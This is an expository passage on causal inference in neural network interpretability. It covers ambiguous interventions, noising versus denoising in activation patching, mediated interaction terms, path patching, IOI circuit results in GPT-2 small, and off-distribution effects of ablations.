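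Spirtes and Scheines, in *Causal Inference of Ambiguous Manipulations*, call an intervention ambiguous when it fixes a defined variable without fixing the variables that define it. Their example is total cholesterol, which combines a harmful kind (LDL) and a protective kind (HDL). In their invented figures, total cholesterol is medium when one kind is high and the other low. Setting it to medium gives a 10 per cent risk of heart disease if only HDL is raised, and 80 per cent if only LDL is raised. Among people whose cholesterol is naturally medium, the risk works out to about 61 per cent, which matches neither intervention.

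A similar confusion occurred in medical research. *Causal Consistency of Structural Equation Models* (2017) recounts that researchers used diets to raise or lower total cholesterol, and that some experiments found that higher cholesterol reduced heart disease while others found the opposite. A randomised trial does not prevent this. Spirtes and Scheines point out that a trial of one diet yields one definite result, and researchers cannot tell from the data that another way of reaching the same total would have given a different result.

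An ambiguous intervention can still have a determinate effect on a particular outcome. If the risk of heart disease depended only on total cholesterol, the sum of LDL and HDL, every way of setting the total would give the same risk. The effect on a second disease caused by HDL alone would still be indeterminate. A determinate effect requires a violation of causal faithfulness, because heart disease must be independent of LDL and HDL given the total, and the graph does not imply that independence. In a neural network, researchers can check for determinacy directly by setting the defined variable to the same value in several ways and comparing the outputs.

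### Causal models with constraints

*Causal Models with Constraints* (Beckers, Halpern and Hitchcock, 2023) extends standard causal models to allow variables that are related by definition. It adds a list of permitted combinations of values to the usual functions. It also adds an operation called disconnecting, which removes a variable's function so that only the constraints limit its value.

In the two-copy network, the constraint is S = H1 + H2, and the output is Y := H1. On a heads run, both hidden units copy the coin and equal 1, so S cannot be set to 1 unless at least one of them is disconnected from the coin. If the experimenter disconnects H1, H2 stays at 1, H1 must become 0, and the output is 0. If the experimenter disconnects H2 instead, H1 stays at 1, H2 becomes 0, and the output is 1. Disconnecting both permits either result, so the output is not determined and the intervention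 is ambiguous in Spirtes and Scheines's sense.

The notation requires researchers to state what they allow to change. It can also mislead, because Beckers and colleagues count a statement about an intervention as true if it holds in every solution. When there is no solution, every statement is therefore true, including both "the output is 0" and "the output is 1". Garrabrant and colleagues also note that models with constraints have no counterpart to d-separation for working out which variables are independent.

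### Heads, directions and features

Many of the variables in interpretability research resemble S more than H1. One example is the combined output of the three name movers in the IOI circuit, heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0. Head 10.7 reads the residual stream after layer 9, so it receives the output of heads 9.6 and 9.9 but not that of head 10.0, which runs in parallel with it. An experimenter could therefore change head 10.7's input by shifting part of the output from head 9.6 to head 10.0, even with the total unchanged. "Name mover output" is a usable causal variable only if such differences are small. Setting the three outputs separately avoids the ambiguity, but then grouping them no longer simplifies the description.

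Directions in activation space raise the question of what to hold fixed. Beckers and colleagues discuss a point on a plane whose horizontal coordinate someone wants to change. The same example works for a two-entry activation. Suppose the activation is (3, 4) and the experimenter wants the first entry to be 4. There are at least three ways to do this:

- Keep the second entry, which gives (4, 4).
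- Keep the direction of the vector, which gives approximately (4, 5.33).
- Keep the length of the vector, which gives (4, 3).

If the next component normalises its input, the second option has no effect, because (3, 4) and (4, 5.33) point in the same direction and so normalise to the same vector. The other two options change the normalised vector.

Researchers usually change the activation along one direction and leave everything perpendicular to it alone. This is a reasonable convention, but the directions for two concepts need not be perpendicular. If one concept lies along (1, 0) and another along (0.6, 0.8), raising the first by 1 also raises the reading of the second by 0.6. Neither concept caused the other to change, because both are measurements of the same vector.

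Sparse autoencoders make such overlaps unavoidable, because they usually have more features than the activation has dimensions. For example, if three unit-length directions lie in a plane, 120 degrees apart, the three linear readings always add to zero, so fixing two fixes the third. One solution is to insert the autoencoder into the network, so that later layers receive its reconstruction instead of the original activation. Each feature is then a value that the network computes, and an experimenter can overwrite it without altering any other function. But modularity now holds for the modified network, which differs from the original wherever the reconstruction is inaccurate.

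### Which actions count as interventions

Researchers first have to decide which changes to a network count as setting a concept such as honesty. In *What is causal about causal models and representations?*, Jørgensen, Gresele and Weichwald (2025) distinguish actions, which people perform in the world, from interventions, which belong to a mathematical model. An interpretation is a rule that matches actions to interventions. Without one, a causal model makes no testable predictions about the effects of actions.

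Jørgensen and colleagues illustrate the problem with a dialogue. Sofia believes that A causes B and predicts that setting B to 5 will leave A's distribution unchanged. Omar does something that makes B equal 5, but A changes too. Sofia replies that he must also have intervened on A, and asks him to try again. When he finds an action that leaves A alone, she takes the result as confirmation. But she would have accepted only an action whose result matched her prediction, so the experiment could not have proved her wrong. The paper shows that under this circular interpretation, every causal model that fits the natural data passes every test.

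The circularity is hard to avoid because it follows from four requirements that each seem reasonable:

1. If an action has exactly the result that the model predicts for an intervention, it counts as that intervention.
2. One action cannot count as two interventions with different predicted results.
3. Whether an action counts as a given intervention does not depend on which other interventions the model includes.
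4. An action that creates dependences the causal graph rules out does not count as an intervention.

Suppose an action changes the data and counts as intervention d. By the fourth requirement, its result is compatible with the graph, so some intervention in the model, perhaps a complicated one on many variables, predicts that result exactly. If we add this intervention to the model's list, the action counts as the added intervention by the first requirement and still counts as d by the third. The second requirement then implies that d and the added intervention have the same predicted result. The action can therefore count as d only if d's prediction was correct, which is Sofia's rule.

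To make a model falsifiable, researchers have to give up at least one requirement. One option Jørgensen and colleagues consider is to drop the first and accept only interventions that set a variable regardless of its usual causes. They apply this rule to a simplified version of the cholesterol example, in which heart disease is a score with an average of 2 × LDL − HDL. In the natural data, the score rises by half a point on average for each extra point of total cholesterol. An action that raises LDL by 1 raises the score by 2, so a model in which total cholesterol causes heart disease wrongly predicts a rise of half a point. Under the circular interpretation, a defender of the model could say that the action also changed how heart disease responds to cholesterol, and so was not an intervention on cholesterol alone.

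Jørgensen and colleagues make an exception for individual neurons because a network's designers built it as a causal model with a known graph, so it is clear what intervening on a neuron means. This also solves a problem for causal abstraction, the study of when a simpler causal model matches a more detailed one. Translating an intervention on a concept into interventions on lower-level variables leaves open what it means to intervene on those variables. In a neural network, this is settled at the level of neurons, whereas most sciences have no level at which it is settled.

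The exception does not cover the translation itself. Jørgensen and colleagues observe that developers might try to make a language model more honest through several different training procedures, and that people share no intuition about whether these are the same intervention. Patches raise the same doubt. Suppose researchers claim that a "harmful request" variable causes refusals, and a patch meant to set that variable to "harmless" doesn't stop the model refusing. If they conclude that the patch must not have set the variable properly, they are following Sofia's rule. They can avoid this by specifying which patches count as setting the variable before they see the outputs.

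One possible rule is to draw the underlying activations at random from natural runs in which the variable has the desired value. This makes the intervention definite, but its result is an average over different ways of setting the variable. The rule also can't be used for values that never occur naturally, such as S = 1.

### Independent mechanisms and joint training

The principle of independent causal mechanisms is easy to confuse with modularity. Modularity means that changing one function leaves the others unchanged. The principle adds that knowing one function should provide no information about the others. *Modularity in Reinforcement Learning via Algorithmic Independence in Credit Assignment* (Chang, Kaushik and colleagues, 2021) defines two mechanisms as independent if the code for one does not help to shorten the description of the other. The paper calls this property "static modularity",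 which makes the two ideas easier to confuse.

A network with two weights satisfies modularity but not the principle of independent mechanisms. Let H := w₁X and Y := w₂H, and train the network to reproduce its input by minimising ½(w₁w₂ − 1)². The weights start as unrelated random numbers. The gradient for w₁ is (w₁w₂ − 1)w₂, so each update to the first weight depends on the second, and vice versa. When training succeeds, w₂ = 1/w₁, so each weight determines the other. But overwriting H with 5 still gives an output of 5w₂, because the intervention does not change w₂.

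Chang and colleagues proved that learning keeps mechanisms independent only if two conditions hold. The mechanisms must start out independent, which rules out shared weights, and the learning signals for different mechanisms must be independent given the previous mechanisms and the record of the run. The second condition fails if the signals share an intermediate quantity. All policy-gradient methods, a common family of reinforcement learning algorithms, violate it because the gradient for each action includes a sum over all the actions. Standard language model training would violate it too, since backpropagation computes every layer's gradient from the same error at the output.

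In one experiment, agents learned a sequence of three decisions and then faced a new task in which only the last decision had to change. A method that met both conditions adapted 13.9 times as efficiently as a standard policy-gradient method. Giving each action its own network helped the policy-gradient method, but it remained less efficient, apparently because training disrupted the two earlier decisions, which were still correct, and then had to restore them.

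Even the successful method keeps the mechanisms independent only within a single update. Chang and colleagues acknowledge that they become dependent over many updates, as one would expect of parts that learn to work together. Jointly trained weights are therefore very unlikely to satisfy the principle. Goyal and Bengio also list the division of knowledge into small, somewhat independent pieces among the properties that deep learning still needs.

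Patching requires only that the other functions stay fixed during a run, so it is not affected by the components having been trained together. Joint training matters when researchers move a component into another model or keep training a model after changing a component. A head trained alongside later layers may do something different when other layers receive its output, and further training can change the later layers in response to an edit.

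## What activation patching measures

Causal mediation analysis explains why noising and denoising the same component often give different results, even when a patch leaves every other function in the network unchanged. The analysis divides the effect of a cause into a part that passes through an intermediate variable, the mediator, and a part that does not. In a patching experiment, the change of prompt is the cause, the patched component is the mediator, and a score such as a logit difference is the outcome.

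### Direct and indirect effects

*Direct and Indirect Effects* (Pearl, 2001) uses the example of a drug that causes headaches. Patients with headaches take aspirin, which also affects the disease, so the drug acts both directly and through aspirin. Researchers could measure the drug's controlled direct effect by giving every patient the same dose of aspirin and comparing treated with untreated patients. The natural direct effect is instead the drug's effect when each patient's aspirin is held at the amount that patient would take without the drug.

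Natural and controlled direct effects can differ. Suppose a patient takes aspirin only when given a drug, and the drug works only in combination with aspirin. The drug's natural direct effect is zero, because the patient takes no aspirin without the drug, but its controlled direct effect at a fixed dose of aspirin is not zero.

The indirect effect has no controlled version, because holding variables constant cannot remove the drug's direct effect on the disease. Pearl's solution was to withhold the drug and give each patient the aspirin they would have taken if they had taken the drug.

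For a network, let a be the clean prompt, a′ the corrupted prompt and M the component. M(a′) is the component's value on the corrupted prompt, and Y(a, M(a′)) is the output when the model runs on the clean prompt with M set to that value. Setting M to its own value changes nothing, so Y(a, M(a)) = Y(a). For one pair of prompts, the effects are:

- Total effect: TE = Y(a) − Y(a′).
- Natural indirect effect, measured by noising: NIE = Y(a) − Y(a, M(a′)).
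- Pure indirect effect, measured by denoising: PIE = Y(a′, M(a)) − Y(a′).
- Pure direct effect, which changes everything except M: PDE = Y(a, M(a′)) − Y(a′).

Studies usually average these over many pairs.

The names are confusing because researchers use them differently. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) takes the definitions above from the epidemiologist Tyler VanderWeele, but Pearl calls the PIE the "natural indirect effect". *Causal Mediation Analysis with Multiple Mediators* avoids the clash by calling the PIE "pure" and the NIE "total".

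Swapping which prompt is called clean turns noising into denoising, so the NIE under one labeling is the negative of the PIE under the other. A reader has to check which prompt the model was running on when the researchers applied the patch to know which quantity a study reports.

### Quantities from two worlds

Y(a, M(a′)) is a cross-world quantity because it is the outcome under a treatment when the mediator takes the value it would have without that treatment. Researchers cannot observe it in a person because, as Pearl notes, they would have to test the same patient both with and without treatment.

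Even perfect trials cannot always determine how many patients would recover if everyone took a drug but kept the aspirin habit they would have had without it. Suppose that half of untreated patients take aspirin and all treated patients do. The drug and aspirin together cure half of all patients, and neither cures anyone alone. The trials would give the same results whether the combination cures the patients who would take aspirin without the drug, in which case half of all patients would recover, or the other patients, in which case none would.

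The usual solution is to assume that the outcome a person would have at each level of the mediator is independent of the level the person would choose in the other world, at least among people with similar recorded traits. In the example, this assumption gives an answer of one quarter. Andrews and Didelez (2020), in *Insights into the "cross-world" independence assumption of causal mediation analysis*, call it hard to verify from data and problematic to justify from background knowledge. *Mediated probabilities of causation* adds that even a randomised experiment cannot enforce it.

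Researchers do not need this assumption for a network, because noising produces Y(a, M(a′)) directly. In a network, M(a′) is a single known value for each prompt, whereas in people it varies with unrecorded traits that may also affect the outcome. Determinism removes the overlap researchers need to estimate mediation effects from natural runs, but it makes the same effects easy to compute by intervention.

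### Gender bias in GPT-2

Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues used this approach in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* (2020) to find which parts of GPT-2 carry gender bias. Their score was the probability of the less stereotypical pronoun divided by that of the more stereotypical one. After "The nurse said that", the model gave "he" a probability of 3.1 per cent and "she" 22.4 per cent, a ratio of about 0.14. Replacing "nurse" with "man" raised the ratio to about 13.1. They defined the total effect as the change in the ratio divided by its original value, here about 92.6.

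They then ran the original sentence with one neuron or attention head set to its value from the altered sentence. Following Pearl, they called the resulting change in output the natural indirect effect. If a is the altered sentence and a′ is the original, this is the pure indirect effect (PIE).

On a set of sentences with ambiguous pronouns, patching 10 of the 144 heads in GPT-2 small had as much effect as patching all of them. The heads also seemed to work independently, since the sum of their separate effects differed from their joint effect by between 0.7 and 11.3 per cent across five sizes of GPT-2. The neurons' separate effects in GPT-2 small added up to 4.0, but patching them all together had an effect of 112.3. Vig and colleagues concluded that neurons combine synergistically.

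The choice of score could explain much of this gap. The ratio of two tokens' probabilities equals e raised to the difference between their logits. Suppose 1,000 neurons each add 0.0047 to that difference. Each alone raises the ratio by about 0.47 per cent, so the separate effects sum to about 470 per cent. Together, they raise it by about 10,900 per cent. The same neurons do not interact when the score is the logit difference, so a claim of synergy needs a stated scale.

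Vig and colleagues also found that the direct and indirect effects of the heads roughly added up to the total effect, which surprised them because the model is so nonlinear. They pointed out that the effects add up this way only if the prompt and the mediator don't interact.

### The interaction term

The NIE is the effect of changing M while the rest of the model runs on the clean prompt. The PIE is the effect of the same change while the rest runs on the corrupted prompt. Subtracting one from the other gives the mediated interaction:

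INT = NIE − PIE = Y(a) − Y(a′, M(a)) − Y(a, M(a′)) + Y(a′).

If INT is zero, the component has the same effect in both settings. If it is positive, the component matters more when the rest of the model has the clean prompt. The total effect is

TE = PIE + PDE + INT = NIE + PDE.

Noising includes the whole interaction in the component's measured effect, while denoising includes none of it. Neither choice is more correct, because the interaction depends on both the component and the rest of the model.

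The two-copy network shows how much the two measures can differ. Let heads (X = 1) be the clean input, tails (X = 0) the corrupted input, and H1 the mediator. The table also includes two variants of the network with different output rules.

| Output rule | Y(1) | Y(0) | Y(1, H1 = 0) | Y(0, H1 = 1) | NIE | PIE | INT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H1 OR H2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| H1 AND H2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
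| H1 − H2 | 0 | 0 | −1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Noising alone would make H1 look irrelevant in the OR network and essential in the AND network, and denoising alone would give the opposite results. The cancelling units in the last row have no interaction, because H1 shifts the output by the same amount whatever H2 does, so INT detects duplication but not cancellation.

Medicine has cases like the AND network. *Simpson's Paradox in COVID-19 Case Fatality Rates* repeats an example from Pearl and Dana Mackenzie, in which a drug activates a protein and then needs that protein to attack the disease. Neither the drug nor the protein works alone, so the PIE and the PDE are both zero and the whole effect is interaction.

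*A proposed clinical and biological interpretation of mediated interaction* (Ikram and VanderWeele, 2015) argues that researchers should study this quantity instead of treating it as a nuisance. Its example of reversible damage is acid reflux, which inflames the oesophagus and can lead to cancer, but the inflammation heals if the reflux stops. The damage therefore causes disease only while the exposure continues, which is mediated interaction. Its example of irreversible damage is a high dose of radiation, which can cause infertility by permanently damaging the gonads, whether or not the exposure continues. This is pure mediation. A head with a large NIE and a PIE near zero resembles the reflux case, because its output matters only while the rest of the model is processing the clean prompt.

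### Routes around a component

Some indirect effects in people cannot be learned even from unlimited randomised experiments. Avin, Shpitser and Pearl (2005), in *Identifiability of Path-Specific Effects*, give the example of AZT, an AIDS drug that can cause pneumonia. Doctors treat pneumonia with antibiotics, and both the pneumonia and the antibiotics affect survival. Suppose researchers want to know how AZT would affect survival if patients received only the antibiotics they would have received without AZT. Each patient's pneumonia status would have to be what it is under AZT when it affects survival directly, but what it is without AZT when it determines the antibiotics.

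Avin and colleagues proved that experiments cannot identify a path-specific effect if a variable affected by the treatment along an included path then influences the outcome along both an included and an excluded path. Researchers call such a variable a recanting witness because, like a witness who changes their story, it would have to respond as if the treatment had been given on one path and withheld on the other. Pearl had already noted that some path-specific effects remain unidentified even in models whose disturbances are all independent.

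The residual stream that a transformer component reads also continues past it, so every component has a route around it. Measuring a head's pure indirect effect (PIE) requires the stream to carry its clean value into the head and its corrupted value around it, which makes the stream a recanting witness. The route around the head also includes the other heads in the same layer.

For this reason, Vaidyanathan and colleagues suspect that noising does not isolate a component's own contribution. However, a recanting witness and an interaction are separate problems. In the two-copy network, neither hidden unit is a recanting witness because each has only one outgoing arrow, but INT is −1. A linear network with a residual stream has a recanting witness at every layer, but INT is always zero. A recanting witness matters when researchers can't rerun the same case under both conditions, but they can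 do this with a network.

Researchers can give a variable a different value for each component that reads it. *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* (2023) distinguishes two kinds of patch on this basis. Overwriting component A's output for every component that reads it measures A's total effect on a later component B. Overwriting only the value that B receives from A measures A's direct effect on B.

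Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*, extend this method to any set of paths. They copy the shared parts of the computational graph until every path from input to output has its own copy of the input. Take a network with two layers and skip connections, G(x) = f₁(A) + A, where A = f₀(x) + x. Written out in full, it has four paths:

f₁(f₀(x₃) + x₂) + f₀(x₁) + x₀.

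If all four copies of x are equal, the result is the ordinary output. The experimenter tests the route through f₀ and then f₁ by changing only x₃. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues show that the resulting output is a deterministic version of the quantity Pearl used to define path-specific effects.

Path patching isolates one path through a network, but the measured effect of that path can still depend on other paths. Consider a residual network with two blocks, f₀(x) = 2x and f₁(z) = z², a clean input of 1 and a corrupted input of 0. Let x₂ be the copy of the input that reaches f₁ directly and x₃ the copy that reaches f₁ through f₀. The clean output is 3² + 3 = 12, and corrupting x₃ alone lowers it to 1² + 3 = 4, a drop of 8. The corrupted output is 0, and restoring x₃ alone raises it to 2² = 4. The two effects differ because f₁ squares the sum x₂ + 2x₃, so the effect of changing x₃ depends on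 the value of x₂.

There are also too many paths to test them all, because each layer with a skip connection doubles the number. GPT-2 small has 12 attention layers and 12 MLPs, which gives about 17 million paths even if each attention layer counts as one function. Researchers therefore have to start with a hypothesis about which paths matter, feed a different input to all the others, and measure how much the output changes.

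Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues tested the standard account of induction, the ability to continue a repeated sequence. If "Nathan" has already appeared in a text, a model that reads another "N" can predict "athan". On this account, a head in the first layer records at each position which token came before. A head in the second layer then finds a position whose record matches the current token and copies the token there.

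They divided this account into three claims about the paths that feed the second-layer heads' queries, keys and values. On their scale, 100 per cent means the loss is unchanged on every example, and 0 per cent means the claim does no better than assuming these heads don't matter. Tested separately, the claims scored between about 49 and 64 per cent, but tested together they scored only 28.2 per cent. The separate scores were misleading because each test left the paths for the other two claims intact. A first revision allowed for first-layer heads that attend to their own position and pass on information about the token there, which raised the joint score to 48.6 per cent.

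### When the interaction is small

Vaidyanathan and colleagues derive a formula for the size of the interaction. Let Ψ be the function that turns the residual stream, at the point where M writes to it, into the final score. Let δ_M be the change in M's output between the two prompts and δ_B the change in everything that bypasses M. The four runs in the definition of INT place the stream at the corners of a parallelogram with sides δ_M and δ_B. If Ψ is smooth, then

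INT = δ_Mᵀ H̄ δ_B,

where H̄ is the matrix of second derivatives of Ψ, averaged over the parallelogram. It follows that

|INT| ≤ ‖δ_M‖ × ‖δ_B‖ × (the largest curvature of Ψ in the parallelogram).

In the proof, integrating the slope of Ψ in the direction of δ_M along two opposite sides gives the NIE and the PIE. Their difference is the integral of the second derivative over the area between those sides. In the squaring example, the second derivative is 2, the output of f₀ changes by 2, and its bypass changes by 1. The interaction is therefore 2 × 2 × 1 = 4, which matches the difference between 8 and 4.

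The interaction is therefore zero if changing the prompt does not affect the component, if it does not affect the bypass, or if the effects of the component and the bypass are additive. It should also be small when the prompts are very similar. To test this, Vaidyanathan and colleagues ranked the attention heads of GPT-2 small by NIE and by PIE on several tasks and computed the rank correlation between the two lists.

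| Task | Corrupted prompt | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Subject–verb agreement | One word changes between singular and plural | 0.996 |
| IOI | The two names swap places | 0.919 |
| Gender bias | A gendered version of the sentence | 0.603 |
| Greater-than (completing a range of years) | The starting year ends in 01 | 0.513 |
| IOI | Three unrelated names | 0.509 |

Agreement was lower in larger models, at 0.15 for IOI with unrelated names in GPT-2 medium and 0.10 for greater-than in GPT-2 XL.

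These correlations cover every head, including the many that barely affect the task. For IOI with unrelated names, 98 of the 144 heads in GPT-2 small have a PIE between −0.012 and 0.006. Some of the disagreement must come from changes in the order of heads that barely matter, so a low correlation alone does not show that the important heads change order. In the IOI circuit, however, the important heads do change order.

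The interaction is often zero or negligible in transformers built by hand. Tracr compiles short programs into transformer weights, so researchers know the correct circuit in advance and can use it to test circuit-finding methods. In 99 of 129 compiled programs, the interaction was below 0.00001 for every component and every pair of inputs. In the other 30, it was zero in nearly half of the cases where a patch changed the output.

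The compiler gives each program variable its own part of the residual stream, and each operation reads only the variables it needs. Patching a component can produce an interaction only if a later operation combines that component's output with something else the corruption changed, for instance by comparing two counts. A method that performs well on such models may therefore perform worse on a trained language model, where components share the stream.

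### What each ranking misses

The IOI circuit is a useful test because Wang and colleagues had already worked out the roles of its heads, partly by ablating whole groups. Vaidyanathan and colleagues measured the effects of every head using 1,000 pairs of prompts, with unrelated names in the corrupted version. The table lists the average effects for six heads, in units of the logit difference.

| Head | Role | PIE | INT | NIE |
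|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9 | Name mover | 2.575 | −2.281 | 0.294 |
| 9.6 | Name mover | 1.085 | −1.558 | −0.473 |
| 10.10 | Backup name mover | 0.481 | −0.368 | 0.113 |
| 10.7 | Negative name mover | −1.614 | 0.365 | −1.249 |
| 8.6 | Steers attention away from the repeated name | −0.021 | 1.236 | 1.214 |
| 5.5 | Helps detect the repeated name | 0.020 | 1.062 | 1.082 |

Noising underestimates the effects of the name movers. Head 9.9 has the highest PIE of all 144 heads but ranks 12th by NIE, because the interaction cancels almost 90% of its pure effect. Head 9.6 drops from 2nd to 142nd, and its negative NIE would lead a researcher to conclude that it harms performance on the task. The four backup heads that most resemble name movers rank between 4th and 12th by PIE but between 15th and 128th by NIE.

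Denoising misses heads that the name movers depend on. Nine heads in the circuit help detect the repeated name. All nine rank in the top 26 by NIE, but only head 5.5 does by PIE, at 19th. Head 8.6, which uses their signal, ranks 1st by NIE and 133rd by PIE.

This pattern comes from the prompts. The corrupted sentence does not contain "Mary", so restoring a head that steers attention between names cannot make the model copy "Mary". Restoring name mover 9.9 can still make the model produce "Mary" because the head's clean output already contains the name. In a clean run, the name is available to several heads, so corrupting one name mover does less damage than corrupting the signal that directs them all.

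Choosing more similar prompts does not solve the problem, because it hides heads whose contribution depends on the rest of the circuit. When the corrupted prompt only swaps the two names, the interaction nearly disappears and the two rankings almost agree, but noising then leaves head 5.5 and three similar heads out of the top 26. With unrelated names, head 5.5 ranks 2nd.

For this reason, Vaidyanathan and colleagues recommend measuring the interaction as a diagnostic. This takes little extra compute, because a researcher who has noised a component needs only one more patched run to denoise it. A large interaction indicates that the component's importance depends on which prompt the rest of the model is processing, and that a ranking based on one type of patch may omit part of the mechanism.

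The averages also hide differences between prompts. For 22 of the 26 heads in the circuit, the standard deviation of the PIE across prompt pairs is larger than the size of its mean. The mean is precise because the study used 1,000 pairs, but it is a poor estimate of a head's effect on any single pair.

### Interactions among components

INT compares a component with the rest of the model as a whole, so it does not identify which other components are involved. For that, Vaidyanathan and colleagues define a cross-interaction between components. For two components A and B,

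effect of noising both = NIE(A) + NIE(B) + xINT(A, B).

Larger sets of components add a term for every group of three or more. Each component matters more once the other is gone if xINT is positive, and less if it is negative.

The sign is easy to misread because duplication makes INT negative but xINT positive. In the two-copy network with OR, noising either hidden unit alone has no effect and noising both has an effect of 1, so xINT is +1. With AND, noising one unit or both has an effect of 1, so xINT is −1.

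The greater-than task has a similar overlap. Ablating MLP 1 of GPT-2 small lowers the score by 0.374, and ablating MLP 2 lowers it by 0.517. Ablating both lowers it by 1.107, which is 0.216 more than the sum, so measuring the two separately understates their combined effect.

Cross-interactions also complicate the explanation of the backup heads. The four that resemble name movers all have a negative INT, which suggests that they duplicate the name movers. If so, ablating the three name movers should increase the backups' NIE, but it barely changes for heads 10.10, 10.1 and 9.0. It changes more for other backups, rising from 0.05 to 0.31 for head 10.2, whose INT is only −0.07, and from −0.36 to +0.24 for head 11.2.

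A positive INT is ambiguous too. The heads that detect the repeated name and the negative name movers both have one. Ablating one of the four heads that steer attention makes the detecting heads less useful, because fewer heads receive their signal, but it also makes the negative name movers less harmful. Without steering head 8.6, for example, the harm from negative name movers 10.7 and 11.10 falls by about half. Researchers can use INT to find the components that need a closer look, but they still have to patch combinations of components to explain a component's INT.

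The largest cross-interaction is between the circuit as a whole and the model's other 118 heads. Ablating the circuit's 26 heads lowers the logit difference by 4.75, but ablating all 144 heads in the model lowers it by only 3.68. Ablating the circuit alone lowered it more on 860 of the 1,000 prompt pairs. Ablating the other 118 heads lowers the logit difference by 1.44 while the circuit is intact, so they help the model, but raises it by 1.08 once the circuit is gone, so they were then pushing the model towards the wrong name.

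Attention heads are the only components that move information between positions, and both prompts end with the same word, so replacing the output of every head gives the last position exactly what it would have on the corrupted prompt. Neither name from the clean prompt appears there, so little in that prompt would make the model favor one over the other. Ablating only the circuit, by contrast, leaves the other 118 heads responding to the clean names without the 26 that normally distinguish between them, a combination that neither prompt produces.

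## When patching creates states no input produces

Ablating the 26 heads of the IOI circuit left GPT-2 small in a state that neither prompt produces. In the two-copy network, setting H1 to 0 on a heads run while H2 stays at 1 also creates a state that no natural input produces. Such internal states are called off-distribution. Interventions can measure effects where overlap fails because they create these states, but the measured effects may be weak evidence of how the network normally works.

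For example, suppose we rebuild the two-copy network with an extra unit D := H2 AND NOT H1 and the output Y := H1 OR D. The output is the same as before for every setting of H1 and H2. On natural runs D is always 0, so H1 alone produces the output. With do(H1 = 0) on a heads run, D switches on and the output stays at 1. That measurement is correct, but it would be wrong to conclude from it that H1 plays no part in producing the output on natural runs. D is a dormant pathway, a route that is inactive on natural inputs but can switch on under an intervention.

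Off-distribution behaviour can also be an accident of training. If H1 and H2 are equal on every natural run, Y := H1 OR H2 and Y := H1 AND H2 give the same output and therefore the same training loss. Patching H1 can distinguish the two rules, but the difference may not matter for the task.

### Why partial patches leave the natural set

Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) proved in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks* that patching some entries of an activation vector and keeping the rest will eventually create an off-distribution state, unless the entries vary freely. Specifically, copying any entries from one vector in a set into another always gives a vector in the set if and only if the set contains every combination of the values that its entries take.

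A set that contains every combination of its entries' values is closed under patching. Conversely, suppose the set is closed, and let t₁, t₂, …, t_d be values that each occur in the corresponding entry of some natural vector. We can start with a natural vector whose first entry is t₁, copy in the second entry of a vector that has t₂ there, and continue to the last entry. Every step stays inside the set, so the set contains (t₁, t₂, …, t_d).

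In the two-copy network, H1 and H2 each take the values 0 and 1, but only two of the four pairs occur, so the set of pairs that occur is not closed under patching. A disc of radius r isn't closed either, because patching one coordinate between the points (r, 0) and (0, r) can give (r, r), which is 1.41r from the centre. Among convex shapes, only boxes with sides parallel to the axes are closed. The theorem does not determine how many patches leave the natural set or how far outside it they land.

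Grant and colleagues also measured the divergence for three common methods: adding the average difference between two classes of activations, replacing an activation with its sparse autoencoder reconstruction, and patching along learned directions. They used the earth mover's distance, which is the smallest average distance the points of one sample must move to match another. For all three methods, the modified activations were further from natural ones than two natural samples were from each other. Grant and colleagues do not conclude that the methods are invalid, because a state can be unnatural in ways that don't affect the output.

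### Choosing a replacement value

An ablation can be unnatural because the component never takes the replacement value on any input, or because it never takes that value alongside the other activations in the run. Setting a component to zero can be unnatural in both ways. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) points out that there is no reason to expect zero to be neutral for a component. As the dose calculations showed, zeroing a component can even push a signal past its value on the opposite prompt.

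Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, distinguish two ways in which a replacement can hurt performance. Deletion removes information that the model needs. Spoofing inserts false information, which makes the model treat the prompt as a different one or leaves it with contradictory signals. Only deletion reflects the component's importance. To keep spoofing small, they replace the component's output with the constant a* that minimises the expected loss:

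a* = argminₐ E[loss(output with the component set to a, original output)].

No replacement that is independent of the prompt can have a lower expected loss than the best constant. If the replacement is random, its expected loss is an average of the expected losses of constants, so it cannot be lower than the smallest of them. Li and Janson therefore attribute any loss above that minimum under zero, mean or resample ablation to spoofing.

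They compared the methods on the attention heads and MLPs of GPT-2 small, using the IOI task. The last column gives the loss from optimal ablation as a share of the loss from each method, for the median component.

| Replacement | How natural it is | Optimal loss as a share |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | Possibly far from any value the component takes | 11.1% |
| Mean over prompts | Near the centre of the natural values, but perhaps not one of them | 33.0% |
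| Value from a random prompt | A natural value, combined with an unrelated prompt | 17.7% |
| Value from a matched prompt | A natural value, combined with a similar prompt | 88.9% |
| Optimal constant | Not necessarily a natural value | 100% |

A natural value can do more damage than an unnatural one. Values from random prompts did more damage than the mean, probably because they carry specific information about the wrong names. Matched prompts avoid most of this conflict, but their activations can still contain information about the original prompt. Li and Janson use "resample ablation" for patching from random prompts, while *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (2026) uses it for patching from counterfactual ones.

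Optimal ablation measures how well the model can perform without a component's information, which is different from what the component normally does. In the two-copy network with OR, setting H1 to 0 always gives the right output because Y then equals H2. Setting H1 to 1 does the same with AND, so optimal ablation gives H1 no importance in either network. Replacing H1 with a random value causes an error in a quarter of runs under either rule. Setting it to 0 causes no errors with OR, but causes an error in half of runs with AND.

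The choice of replacement sometimes makes no difference. *Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025) studied a model that had learned from examples to give answers one higher than the correct sum. Ablating the heads responsible for the extra 1 returned the model to ordinary addition on every test case, whether the replacement was zero, a mean or a matched activation.

Circuits are often more sensitive, because testing a circuit means ablating everything outside it. *Circuit Condensation* (2026) built circuits with matched replacements and then tested them with mean ablation. On a Python documentation task, circuit accuracy fell to zero in Gemma-3-1B and Llama-3.2-3B but was still 0.92 in Llama-3.2-1B. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026), the accuracy of subject–verb agreement circuits fell to between 0.33 and 0.51 under zero ablation. *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits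 from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) found that circuits had to be larger to perform well under zero ablation. Its explanation is that zeroing even an irrelevant component can disturb relevant ones in later layers.

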